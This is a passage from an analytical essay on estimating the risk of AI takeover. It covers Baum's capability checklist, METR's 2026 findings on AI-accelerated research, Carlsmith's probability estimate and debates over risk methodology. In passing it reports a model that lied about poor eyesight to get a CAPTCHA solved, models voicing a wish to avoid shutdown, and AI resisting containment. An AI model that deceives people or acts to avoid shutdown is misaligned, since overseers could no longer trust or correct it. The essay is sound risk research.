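| C1 Intelligence amplification | The AI raises its own abilities, for example by rewriting its code or gaining computing power | Only in narrow domains; a large gap |
| C2 Strategizing | It plans for distant goals in complex settings, against intelligent opposition | Poor even at basic tasks |
| C3 Social manipulation | It gets people and institutions to help it, knowingly or not | Substantial promise, with serious flaws |
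| C4 Hacking | It exploits security flaws for its own ends | A tool for human hackers; a significant gap |
| C5 Technology research | It leads the development of technologies that give it power over people | A tool for human scientists; a significant gap |
| C6 Economic productivity | It earns resources, or automates the economy until people are unnecessary | Substantial promise, but doubtful business models |
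| C7 Dangerous goals | It pursues goals that lead to catastrophe, on purpose or as a side effect | Unresolved |

The formula cannot produce a number because Baum gives no rule for combining the six capabilities. The capabilities also help one another. For example, an AI that is good at persuasion can get people to reveal their passwords, and one that earns money can buy computing power. Baum warns that an AI might not need all six to take over, and that having all six might not be enough.

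Baum considered strategizing arguably the most important capability, and the evidence for it was the weakest. Researchers had asked GPT-4 for sentences that still make sense with their words in reverse order. It offered "We need both to survive", which becomes "Survive to both need we". This is a small test for judging whether an AI could outwit humanity, but Baum cited similar failures on other planning tasks. Some models had also produced text about wanting to avoid shutdown, but he pointed out that they might only have been imitating their training data.

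On intelligence amplification, he described experiments in which language models improved by training on material they had written themselves, including a million programming problems with solutions. The gains were confined to subjects like coding and mathematics. He rated the models higher on manipulation because they are best at language, and one had reportedly persuaded a worker to solve an online test for it by claiming to be a person with poor eyesight. But models also made things up, and some of their fluent advice missed the point.

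Baum concluded that current models had a low, perhaps very low, probability of being capable of takeover. He did not put it at zero because the models might have abilities nobody had noticed, the list of requirements for takeover might be wrong, or the models might be hiding what they could do.

Baum set out two opposing arguments about goals. The first is that training gives a language model the aim of choosing the best next piece of text, and in principle it could pursue that aim by seizing all the world's computers, which doesn't require people to survive. The second is that a model that has only learned patterns in text may have no idea that there is a world to seize. Baum saw that the second argument is only limited reassurance, because a model with no grasp of the outside world probably couldn't take it over anyway.

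He was less certain about future models. He thought they would probably pose little risk, because deep learning, the technique behind them, seemed to have fundamental limits. Developers might also run short of good training text or of money for computing power. But experts disagreed about all this, and models had already surprised them.

Baum therefore advised governments to monitor the characteristics on his list and be ready to act more forcefully if they changed. Until then, he thought, stronger measures might be unwarranted. His example of an extreme measure was the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for a worldwide moratorium, backed if necessary by air strikes on data centres. Baum thought this could increase the risk of nuclear war.

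### The same comparison in late 2026

Baum said he would worry much more about intelligence amplification if existing models were doing most of the leading research on new ones. In 2024, companies were making progress mainly through industrial research and heavy spending on computing power. By 2026, there was evidence that this had begun to change at Anthropic, one of the leading companies and the maker of the Claude models.

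METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's staff reviewed data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

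The main published measurement is a score that combines many tests of ability. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or its models less tuned to such tests than other companies' models.

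Readers cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted it, saying it could help competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the results from public models alone could also be explained by a single jump in progress, with the pace otherwise unchanged. He thinks the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule that out. A risk analyst would therefore record a doubling as METR's best estimate and note separately that outsiders can judge only part of the evidence for it.

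Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that if the pace of AI progress doubled, researchers would be improving algorithms two to three times as fast as before. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. AI progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms. Suppose each had been contributing one unit of progress a year. If the total doubles from two to four while computing power still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, which is triple their earlier contribution.

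Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simplified model the two matter equally, and progress grows only with the square root of labour, so doubling algorithmic progress takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. She raises the estimate for tripling to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up. The result is sensitive to her assumptions. If labour mattered twice as much as experiments, tripling progress would take only about five times the labour. But even that speed-up would mean that AI was doing a great deal of the work.

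AI was not necessarily directing the work, however. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but is still much worse than them at judging which goals to pursue. Baum's condition may therefore be close to holding for the labour of AI research while people still choose its direction. Either way, intelligence amplification has advanced well beyond models that wrote their own practice problems.

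Strategizing has improved too, though it is harder to say by how much. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original results showed time horizons doubling every four months. METR has since added tasks that would take people far longer, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. The tasks are largely in software, and a model that cannot plan is unlikely to finish a long programming task, so GPT-4's trouble with reversible sentences is weak evidence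 about current models.

Several people have questioned what these figures mean. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a rise from 3 minutes to 30 is much less impressive than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. His correction shrinks gains within that range and leaves gains on longer tasks largely intact. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts based on test scores with data from work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the forecast task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. This is a serious objection to using time horizons to predict what AI can do in a real office, but a weaker one to the claim that models plan much better than they did in 2024.

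METR's own results show a weakness in the models' judgement. Newsroom America reports that when models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Baum's definition of strategizing also includes planning against intelligent opponents. A long programming task has no opponent, so success at it is only indirect evidence that an AI could outmanoeuvre governments and companies.

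On hacking, Baum mainly distinguished between AI as a tool that people use and AI that carries out operations by itself. That gap has narrowed sharply, because in 2026 models from several companies broke into real outside systems during security tests. People had set the tasks, so the incidents are better evidence of what AI can do than of AI pursuing its own goals.

The evidence from Anthropic is also evidence of ability in technology research, because AI research is a form of it. Baum had described models as assistants to human scientists, but running experiments at a skilled person's level is more than assistance. He was mainly concerned about an AI that invents surveillance or military technology to gain power over people, and success in AI research does not show that a model could do this.

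On economic productivity, the doubts about business models look weaker now that Anthropic has had what Newsroom America calls a "blockbuster IPO", though investors' confidence is not the same as profit. Because the money belongs to the company and its shareholders, the IPO matters more for Baum's gradual scenario, in which people willingly hand the economy over, than for one in which an AI buys its own computers. Baum had already found that AI showed substantial promise in social manipulation, so further progress there would change his overall comparison least.

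Goals remain the most disputed item. The hopeful argument, that language models have learned only patterns in text, is harder to defend for systems that can run a research experiment as well as a skilled person. But an AI's ability to do something is not evidence that it would choose to. This dispute has become more important because, in the formula, the effect of P_K depends on the probability that an AI could take over. If that probability is one in a million, it hardly matters whether P_K is 0.1 or 0.9. If it were 50%, the same disagreement would move the overall risk from 5% to 45%. These figures are only illustrations, and risk analysts dispute whether such probabilities mean anything.

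### Would Baum's rule now call for stronger governance?

Baum advised more aggressive measures if the characteristics on his list changed significantly, and several of them have. Intelligence amplification and hacking have changed most, and strategizing has improved enough that his main reason for reassurance no longer holds as he stated it. On any ordinary reading, his rule now supports stronger governance than he recommended in 2024.

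METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July 2026 were low. METR does not approve such claims automatically; in May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. But Baum wanted governments to act on warning signs before the danger arrived, because they might be unable to act after a takeover. Low risk from today's models is therefore a reason to act on those signs while governments still can.

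The rule gives less guidance on what to do. Baum mentions halting research until developers have resolved a danger, and he favours measures that also help with other problems, such as stronger institutions for governing AI. His objection to enforcing a moratorium with air strikes still applies, because nuclear war is no less dangerous than before. He also never defined a "significant" change, so a government could dismiss any change as too small.

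Anthropic's own policy sets a more precise threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to Cotra, it requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI automation as a plausible cause. The company can meet the threshold by either observing or expecting such progress. In a securities filing in early November 2026, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought METR's findings, published the same week, showed that the company had already crossed it. METR found it plausible that the July models had crossed the company's early warning line.

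A government that followed Baum's plan for monitoring might also learn of warning signs late, or not at all, if it relied on public information. Baum himself worked mainly from published research and news reports, and he partly foresaw this problem, noting that developers did not always disclose how their models worked. In 2026 the clearest warning sign came from confidential data that Anthropic allowed METR to see.

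### RAND's assessment for the US government

Baum examined AI alone, but governments also have to decide how much attention it deserves compared with other dangers. The US Congress asked for help with this in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. According to the summary of the resulting report, the Department of Homeland Security's science directorate and the Federal Emergency Management Agency turned to the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, which RAND runs. The report's lead author was Henry Willis, who later gave the SRA talk on mirror life.

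The Act's definition of a global catastrophic risk, as quoted by Pielke in *Global Existential Risks*, covers events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Human extinction would qualify, but so would much smaller disasters, and the definition has no minimum number of deaths. Congress named six hazards: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics, and supervolcanoes. AI was therefore on the same official list as some of the profession's most familiar subjects, even though it had no record of catastrophes.

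RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, published in 2024, describes the causes of each hazard and the uncertainties about it. It estimates likelihood and consequences only "where feasible", which is a necessary qualification because the evidence is so uneven. Unlike asteroid impacts, an AI catastrophe has no base rate, and a reader who saw probabilities for the two side by side could easily mistake them for the same sort of estimate.

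The report also considers whether each risk is likely to change over the next decade. This may be the more useful question for AI, because an analyst who cannot say how large a risk is may still have good grounds for saying that it is growing, as the evidence on Baum's characteristics shows.

In Pielke's reading, the report does not class climate change as an existential risk, because its effects, though serious, are local and regional. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the report, had suggested a few months earlier that AI might resemble climate change. In RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), he said he was less worried about a sudden event than about incremental harms that get worse over time, a possibility he called "a slow-moving catastrophe". If many separate harms do not add up to an existential risk for climate change, anyone who fears a gradual AI catastrophe has to explain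 why they would for AI. One possible answer is that AI could weaken the institutions people need to repair the damage, which is the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe.

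## Can the probability of an AI catastrophe be estimated at all?

Barrett and Baum left every probability in their fault tree blank, but Carlsmith (2021) estimated probabilities for a similar argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, divided the case for an AI takeover into six claims about the period up to 2070. He gave each claim a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true.

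| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. People will be able to build, and afford, highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how to gain power | 65% |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do so but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
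| 5. This will grow until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six gives the overall estimate:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051

The product is about 5%. Each figure is conditional on the earlier claims being true, so multiplying them does not require the claims to be independent. The storage tank calculation did require independence, which was its weak point.

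Carlsmith called his estimate "highly-unstable" and asked readers to treat the numbers as tentative. He gave them because he thought a phrase like "significant risk" would be vaguer. The 5% estimate excludes people's misuse of AI. He regarded it as a lower bound even for the risk of AI takeover, since a takeover could happen without all six claims being true. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, despite having little other incentive. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

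### How far the answer moves

Modest disagreements about six factors can lead to a large disagreement about their product. The table below shows the effect of shifting all six of Carlsmith's figures by the same number of percentage points, with each capped at 100%.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| All six 10 points lower | 1.6% |
| All six 10 points higher | 12.7% |
| All six 20 points lower | 0.4% |
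| All six 20 points higher | 26% |

Two people could each assign every claim a probability within 20 percentage points of Carlsmith's and still reach final estimates that differ by a factor of about 70. When he tried low and high figures himself, his answers ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. A reactor regulator would be unlikely to accept a calculation whose result varies this much.

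A change of ten percentage points affects the answer most when it is made to the smallest factors. Raising the third claim from 40% to 50% multiplies the answer by 1.25, while adding ten points to the second multiplies it by only 1.125. Progress in AI since 2021 bears mainly on the first two claims. Treating both as certain and keeping the other four figures gives 9.9%. But the other figures might have to change too, because Carlsmith took some comfort in researchers having up to 50 years to learn how to control what AI systems aim for, and they will have had less time if powerful systems arrive early.

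The number of steps also affects the estimate. Suppose someone is reluctant to assign more than 80% to any claim about the future. They would then give a three-step argument at most 51%, a six-step argument 26%, and a twelve-step argument 7%, even if the longer versions only spell out what the shorter ones assumed. Carlsmith knew of this problem and reworked his argument into three claims, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. The match only weakly confirms the first estimate, since he already knew that estimate and had tried to keep his figures consistent.

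### Does a probability need repeated trials?

The simplest objection to Carlsmith's 5% figure is that a probability describes how often something happens over many trials. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) calls this the frequentist notion of probability. If this is the only legitimate notion, the 5% figure is meaningless, because an event that has never happened and could happen only once has no probability.

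The usual reply is the Bayesian one, that a probability expresses how strongly someone believes an event will happen. Giving an AI takeover a 5% probability means considering it as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn in which five of the 100 balls are red. Anyone who rejects such probabilities also has to reject much of probabilistic risk assessment. Core meltdowns are too rare for analysts to estimate their probability at a plant by counting past cases. Analysts instead combine failure records for pumps and valves with judgements about operators, rare floods and the structure of the fault tree, so their estimate is also a degree of belief.

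In another case, some engineers warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up after liftoff in 1986. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares their warning with warnings about AI and points out that the engineers had no large statistical trials either, so the two cases differ only in degree. The article concludes that when people cannot avoid a choice, and doing nothing is itself an option, they have to work with imprecise and contested expert judgements. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only "objective" probabilities count. But the difference in degree can still be large, since the *Challenger* engineers had inspected damaged seals from earlier flights and understood how the cold might make them fail.

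The Bayesian reply allows an analyst to state a probability for an AI catastrophe, but does not ensure that the probability is a good one. Suppose one analyst begins at 1% and another at one in a million, and both then see evidence that is 20 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. By Bayes' theorem, the first should move to about 17% and the second to about one in 50,000. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but their estimates still differ by a factor of more than 8,000. With a turbine, years of operating data would bring their estimates together. Beard and colleagues note that starting beliefs matter far more for existential risks because there is so little evidence to correct them.

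Having some data does not always help much, either. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the chance that research on altered influenza viruses would cause a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, in which someone in a laboratory becomes infected and the infection then escapes, but they differed by a factor of more than ten million.

Few serious critics of AI risk estimates now argue that probabilities require repeated trials. In the best-known critique, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) largely agree that a unique event can in principle be given a probability. They object to the quality of the estimates and to what governments might do with them.

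### What a single number hides

A legitimate probability can still mislead readers if they think it is better founded than it is. Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk analyst and the first-named author of the SRA's glossary, has long argued that analysts should state the strength of their knowledge alongside any probability. He and his colleague Roger Flage proposed a rough test under which knowledge is weak if the analysis rests on strong simplifications, reliable data are missing, experts disagree, or nobody understands the phenomenon well enough to model it.

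By that test, Carlsmith's 5% rests on weak knowledge in all four respects, and he admits most of this. He says that his claims are too imprecise for a prediction market. He suspects that detailed visions of the future like his are generally wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them thought of. He also notes that the people he talks to most about AI are heavily selected for being worried about it. A risk analyst following Aven would include these caveats whenever citing the 5%, but in practice people quote it without them.

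The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, uses one set of terms for how likely something is and another for how confident its authors are in the finding. The confidence rating combines the quality of the evidence with the amount of agreement about it. Beard and colleagues recommend this system as a model. They found that existential risk researchers tended to give precise figures and hedge them in vague language, partly for fear that admitting uncertainty would make them less credible.

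A second rating is useful when people can gather more evidence before they decide. For a bet that someone must place today, a strict Bayesian might rightly answer that the 5% already takes the weak evidence into account, so the second rating adds nothing. Someone betting on one coin toss should treat a fair coin and a coin of unknown bias alike, because both have a 50% chance of landing heads. But if the person may toss the coin a few times before betting, the practice tosses are useful only with the unknown coin. Weak knowledge about AI similarly strengthens the case for research and for policies that governments can tighten or relax later, and the 5% alone does not show how weak that knowledge is.

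### The dispute over the Reactor Safety Study

Risk analysts had a very similar argument about nuclear power in the 1970s. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Reactor Safety Study, which Jackson and colleagues describe as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. A team led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen estimated that a reactor would have a core meltdown about once in 20,000 years of operation. The study's summary for general readers compared the danger from a hundred reactors with that from meteorites.

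Critics doubted that anyone could know such small probabilities, and the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In its 1978 report, the group supported the method and thought regulators should use it more. But it could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, and it concluded that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. The group blamed patchy data and faulty statistics, among other things. It also thought the summary described the study poorly.

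In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of the overall accident risk reliable, though it did not abandon fault trees. Two months later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, after a stuck valve let coolant escape and the operators misread what was happening. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden breaking of a large pipe. The Reactor Safety Study had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk, and the accident made this finding look valuable. Interest in PRA revived, and in 1995 the NRC adopted a policy of using it more widely in regulation.

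The method therefore recovered from the loss of its most famous estimate. Engineers went on using it to find weak points and compare designs, which can work even if the overall probability is badly wrong. Defenders of AI risk estimates could reasonably hope for the same. Carlsmith said that his main purpose was to help people disagree productively, and his six claims do show where a sceptic and a worried researcher differ. But the reactor analysts could improve their estimates over time with records of real valves, pumps and operators, while Carlsmith had no such records for his six claims.

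### What if the argument itself is wrong?

Lewis's group criticised uncertainty that the analysts had tried to express and had understated. An analysis may also contain a mistake that its authors know nothing about. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how much this matters for very small probabilities. When a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, they argued, it really gives the chance on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

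P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the report looks very solid, so that the chance of a serious flaw is only one in a thousand. Suppose also that a catastrophe would be unlikely even if there were a flaw, again with a chance of one in a thousand. The total is:

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001001

The estimated chance of catastrophe has risen from one in a billion to just over one in a million. Almost all of the new figure comes from the second term, which the report left out, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the answer.

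It is not pessimistic to assume that one in a thousand arguments is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. Mistakes can enter through the underlying theory, the model or the calculations. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of an American nuclear test in 1954 knew the relevant physics, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

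Ord and colleagues took their main example from particle physics. Before an American collider opened, physicists estimated that its chance of turning the Earth into an exotic form of matter was below two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had even a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a mistake somewhere would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimate. The argument did have a flaw. It treated the Earth's survival as straightforward evidence of safety, and nobody noticed until the collider had run for five years. The corrected estimate was even lower than the original, but nobody knew that during those five years.

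According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist later went much further in a talk about the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva and spoke of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. Suppose the chance of a flaw in the safety argument were one in a billion, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were also one in a billion. The chance of disaster would then be 10⁻¹⁸, which is still 10²² times the figure in the talk.

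Analysts can reduce this kind of uncertainty by finding independent arguments for the same conclusion. If three independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a billion. The physicists did roughly this when they assessed the danger that the Geneva collider would create black holes. They argued that the black holes would evaporate, that any which did not evaporate would be unable to shed their electric charge, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Analysts have no comparable observational evidence for judging the danger from AI.

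### The effect on estimates for AI

For an estimate as high as Carlsmith's 5%, the formula does not show whether the true risk is higher or lower. Suppose there is a 30% chance that his argument is badly flawed. The total falls to 3.8% if the chance of catastrophe in that case is 1%, but rises to 9.5% if that chance is 20%. Ord and colleagues say that the correction raises an estimate only when it is extremely low. The same correction would lower an estimate that was close to certainty.

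The formula applies more clearly to someone who thinks an AI takeover is impossible and so sets P(X|A) to zero. If there is a 10% chance that the reasoning is wrong, and a 2% chance of a takeover in that case, the total probability is 0.2%. The 2% is arbitrary, as the sceptic may object, and Ord and colleagues concede that hardly anyone knows what value to give P(X|not A) even for a collider. Narayanan and Kapoor raise the same difficulty against the forecasters, because no model can calculate the probability that it is itself wrong. An analyst who takes the possibility of error seriously will therefore produce a figure that is partly a guess.

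Ord and colleagues argue that this way of reasoning does not forbid everyday acts such as dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that dropping one will not destroy the world. When no plausible mechanism connects an action to a disaster, they say, not taking the action is just as likely to cause one, so the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* responds to a related worry, that a big enough imagined harm could justify any precaution however unlikely the harm was, by arguing that this hardly applies to AI because the probabilities people give are far from tiny. The estimates are indeed far from tiny, but this will not persuade anyone who thinks they are greatly exaggerated.

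### Does the concept of risk fit general AI?

A more radical objection concerns the definition of risk. *Risk and artificial general intelligence* (*AI & Society*, 2024) argues that existing definitions are ill suited to AI that can do almost anything. If this is right, better data would not help, because analysts would be measuring the wrong thing.

One difficulty is that Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk begins with a list of scenarios, which nobody could complete for a general-purpose AI system. Jackson and colleagues add that experts on catastrophic AI risk disagree about the structure of the scenarios as well as the numbers in them. Analysts studying a reactor may disagree about how often a valve sticks, but they agree on what parts the reactor has.

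An AI might also respond to attempts to control it. Carlsmith observes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, whereas a power-seeking AI would be working against the people who wanted to contain it. A fault tree with fixed probabilities represents this badly, since each new safeguard could change what the AI does next. Risk analysts have some experience with adaptive attackers from their work on terrorism and cyberattacks, but they have not had to deal with an attacker more capable than themselves.

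It is also unclear how much preventive effort is assumed in an overall probability of AI catastrophe. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay contrasted AI with asteroids, for which analysts can first work out the chance of a collision if nobody intervenes. It is hard to say what "no intervention" would mean for AI, because AI would not exist without human activity and developers make their systems more controllable partly because customers want products that follow instructions. Beard and colleagues generally assume that people will go on reducing a risk about as much as they do now, and suspect that this usually overstates the danger. Two forecasters may give different figures only because they made different assumptions about future safety work.

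These difficulties are serious for measurement, but they do not show that AI lies outside the concept of risk. The broadest definition of risk in the SRA's glossary, the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence, clearly covers an AI takeover. Kaplan and Garrick's category "other" also covers scenarios that nobody has listed. This category is a small remainder for a reactor, but it might hold most of the risk for general AI, in which case a government would not learn much from a probability for the listed scenarios.

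### Are the estimates good enough for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways a forecaster could justify an estimate to someone who doubts it. The first is to use past cases, but they think the cases usually proposed, such as the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

The second way is to deduce the probability from a reliable theory. Asteroids are the exception where this is possible. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and physicists can use data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. No comparable theory exists for technological progress or how governments will behave.

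The remaining method is to rely on the forecaster's own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In one forecasting tournament, the estimates of the more worried AI experts were at least a hundred times higher than those of the less worried professional forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that comparing forecasters' records on other questions cannot show which of them exaggerate rare dangers.

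Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one forecast in a hundred, and then only slightly. Their average scores differ by about 0.0001 on a standard measure, while chance makes the score on a single forecast vary by about 0.3. The effect of chance on an average shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, so even after ten million forecasts it would be as large as the difference between the two. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that telling the two forecasters apart with confidence would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts. They conclude that exaggerating small probabilities in this way is "empirically undetectable".

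That conclusion is too strong, because comparing total scores is an inefficient way to look for the fault. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. If 1% had been right, there would have been about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A few hundred forecasts of rare events could therefore reveal a gross exaggeration. But the result would carry over to an AI catastrophe only if the events were comparable with one, which brings back the reference class problem.

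In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor object to using such figures in policy partly on grounds of political legitimacy. They argue that a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If it wants to stop companies from releasing their models openly, it owes them an explanation, and a number with no method behind it is not an explanation. They do not object to forecasts as academic work, or to companies using them privately. They would like governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the danger.

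In Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), the podcast's host dismissed Narayanan and Kapoor's essay as "a simple misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian epistemology". This misses most of the essay's argument, which accepts that unique events can have probabilities. It would be a fair answer to someone who denied that. A reader who commented below the essay raised a better objection. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI would increase it. The reader also asked why policies should have to do good if the risk is negligible, but not if it is high.

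Narayanan and Kapoor's partial answer is that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom. *Big Bang, Low Bar* takes nearly the opposite view, that the greater the possible harm, the less probable it has to be before a warning deserves attention. The astronomer Carl Sagan, whom Beard and colleagues quote, wanted apocalyptic predictions to meet "higher standards of evidence" than others. These positions can be partly reconciled, because a weakly supported warning of a very large harm can justify paying for an investigation without justifying a ban. The main disagreement is about what to do if the investigation remains inconclusive while the technology advances.

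Regulators have begun to ask for estimates anyway. The code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act calls on developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code does not define these methods and experts do not agree on what they are.

### Which methods do reviewers prefer?

Risk analysts were looking for better ways to estimate the risk of human extinction well before the recent argument about AI. In the journal *Risk Analysis*, Tonn and Stiefel (2013) observed that researchers and commissions had given high estimates of this risk without a rigorous method. They evaluated seven methods, partly by how much effort each would take. Besides familiar methods, such as asking people for a probability, they considered new ones, such as asking people to imagine particular routes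 to extinction before giving a figure, or using computers to generate large numbers of possible worlds.

One of the methods lets an assessor leave part of the probability unassigned. In Beard and colleagues' example, an assessor might decide that humanity's ability to adapt supports a 30% probability of surviving the next thousand years and a 10% probability of not surviving. The other 60% stays unassigned because the evidence does not settle it. This comes closer to Aven's demand than a single figure does, because it shows how much the assessor does not know.

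Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard. Of their sources, 45% relied at least partly on someone's opinion, without direct reference to data, a model or an analytical argument. Every source on the threat from AI was in this group. They then rated ten methods, informally, on four criteria:

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
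|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large existing models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's judgement | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys of opinion | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
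| Weighted combinations of opinions | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured expert elicitation | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

No method did well on everything. Adapting large existing models, such as climate models, rated highest for rigour and usefulness together, but nobody has a comparable model of AI and society. Bayesian networks resemble fault trees but are better suited to causes that depend on one another, and at the time nobody had applied them directly to existential risk. For AI, Beard and colleagues recommended replacing loose surveys with structured expert elicitation, in which experts explain their reasons and revise their figures after seeing other people's. Carlsmith's estimate is mainly one person's judgement, a method they rated very low for its handling of uncertainty. But he set out his reasons for others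 to challenge, which the reviewers wanted more people to do.

The two reviews differ on how to use results from several methods. Tonn and Stiefel wanted a panel of experts to form an overall judgement from all the results. Beard and colleagues feared that this would blur useful differences between the methods and introduce new biases, and preferred that researchers choose whichever methods suited their purpose.

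Baum published a reply to the second review, which GCRI called "excellent" in a short notice of the reply, *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. Baum separated the probability of an initial event, such as a nuclear war, from the probability that it would go on to destroy civilisation, which depends on how well the survivors cope. He also found that the easier a method is to use, the poorer its results tend to be. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted this trade-off but thought that researchers could easily improve both ease of use and the quality of results. As an example, their first article had pointed out that a few hours of training with free tools can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, yet few people who publish estimates mention having had any.

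In his reply, Baum also questioned how often anyone needs the probability. A company that can cheaply prevent its model from helping people make a pathogen should do so whether the risk of catastrophe is 5% or 0.05%. A government considering a halt to AI development has a harder decision, because it cannot weigh the high cost of a halt without some view of how large the risk is.

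## What can stand in for a missing base rate?

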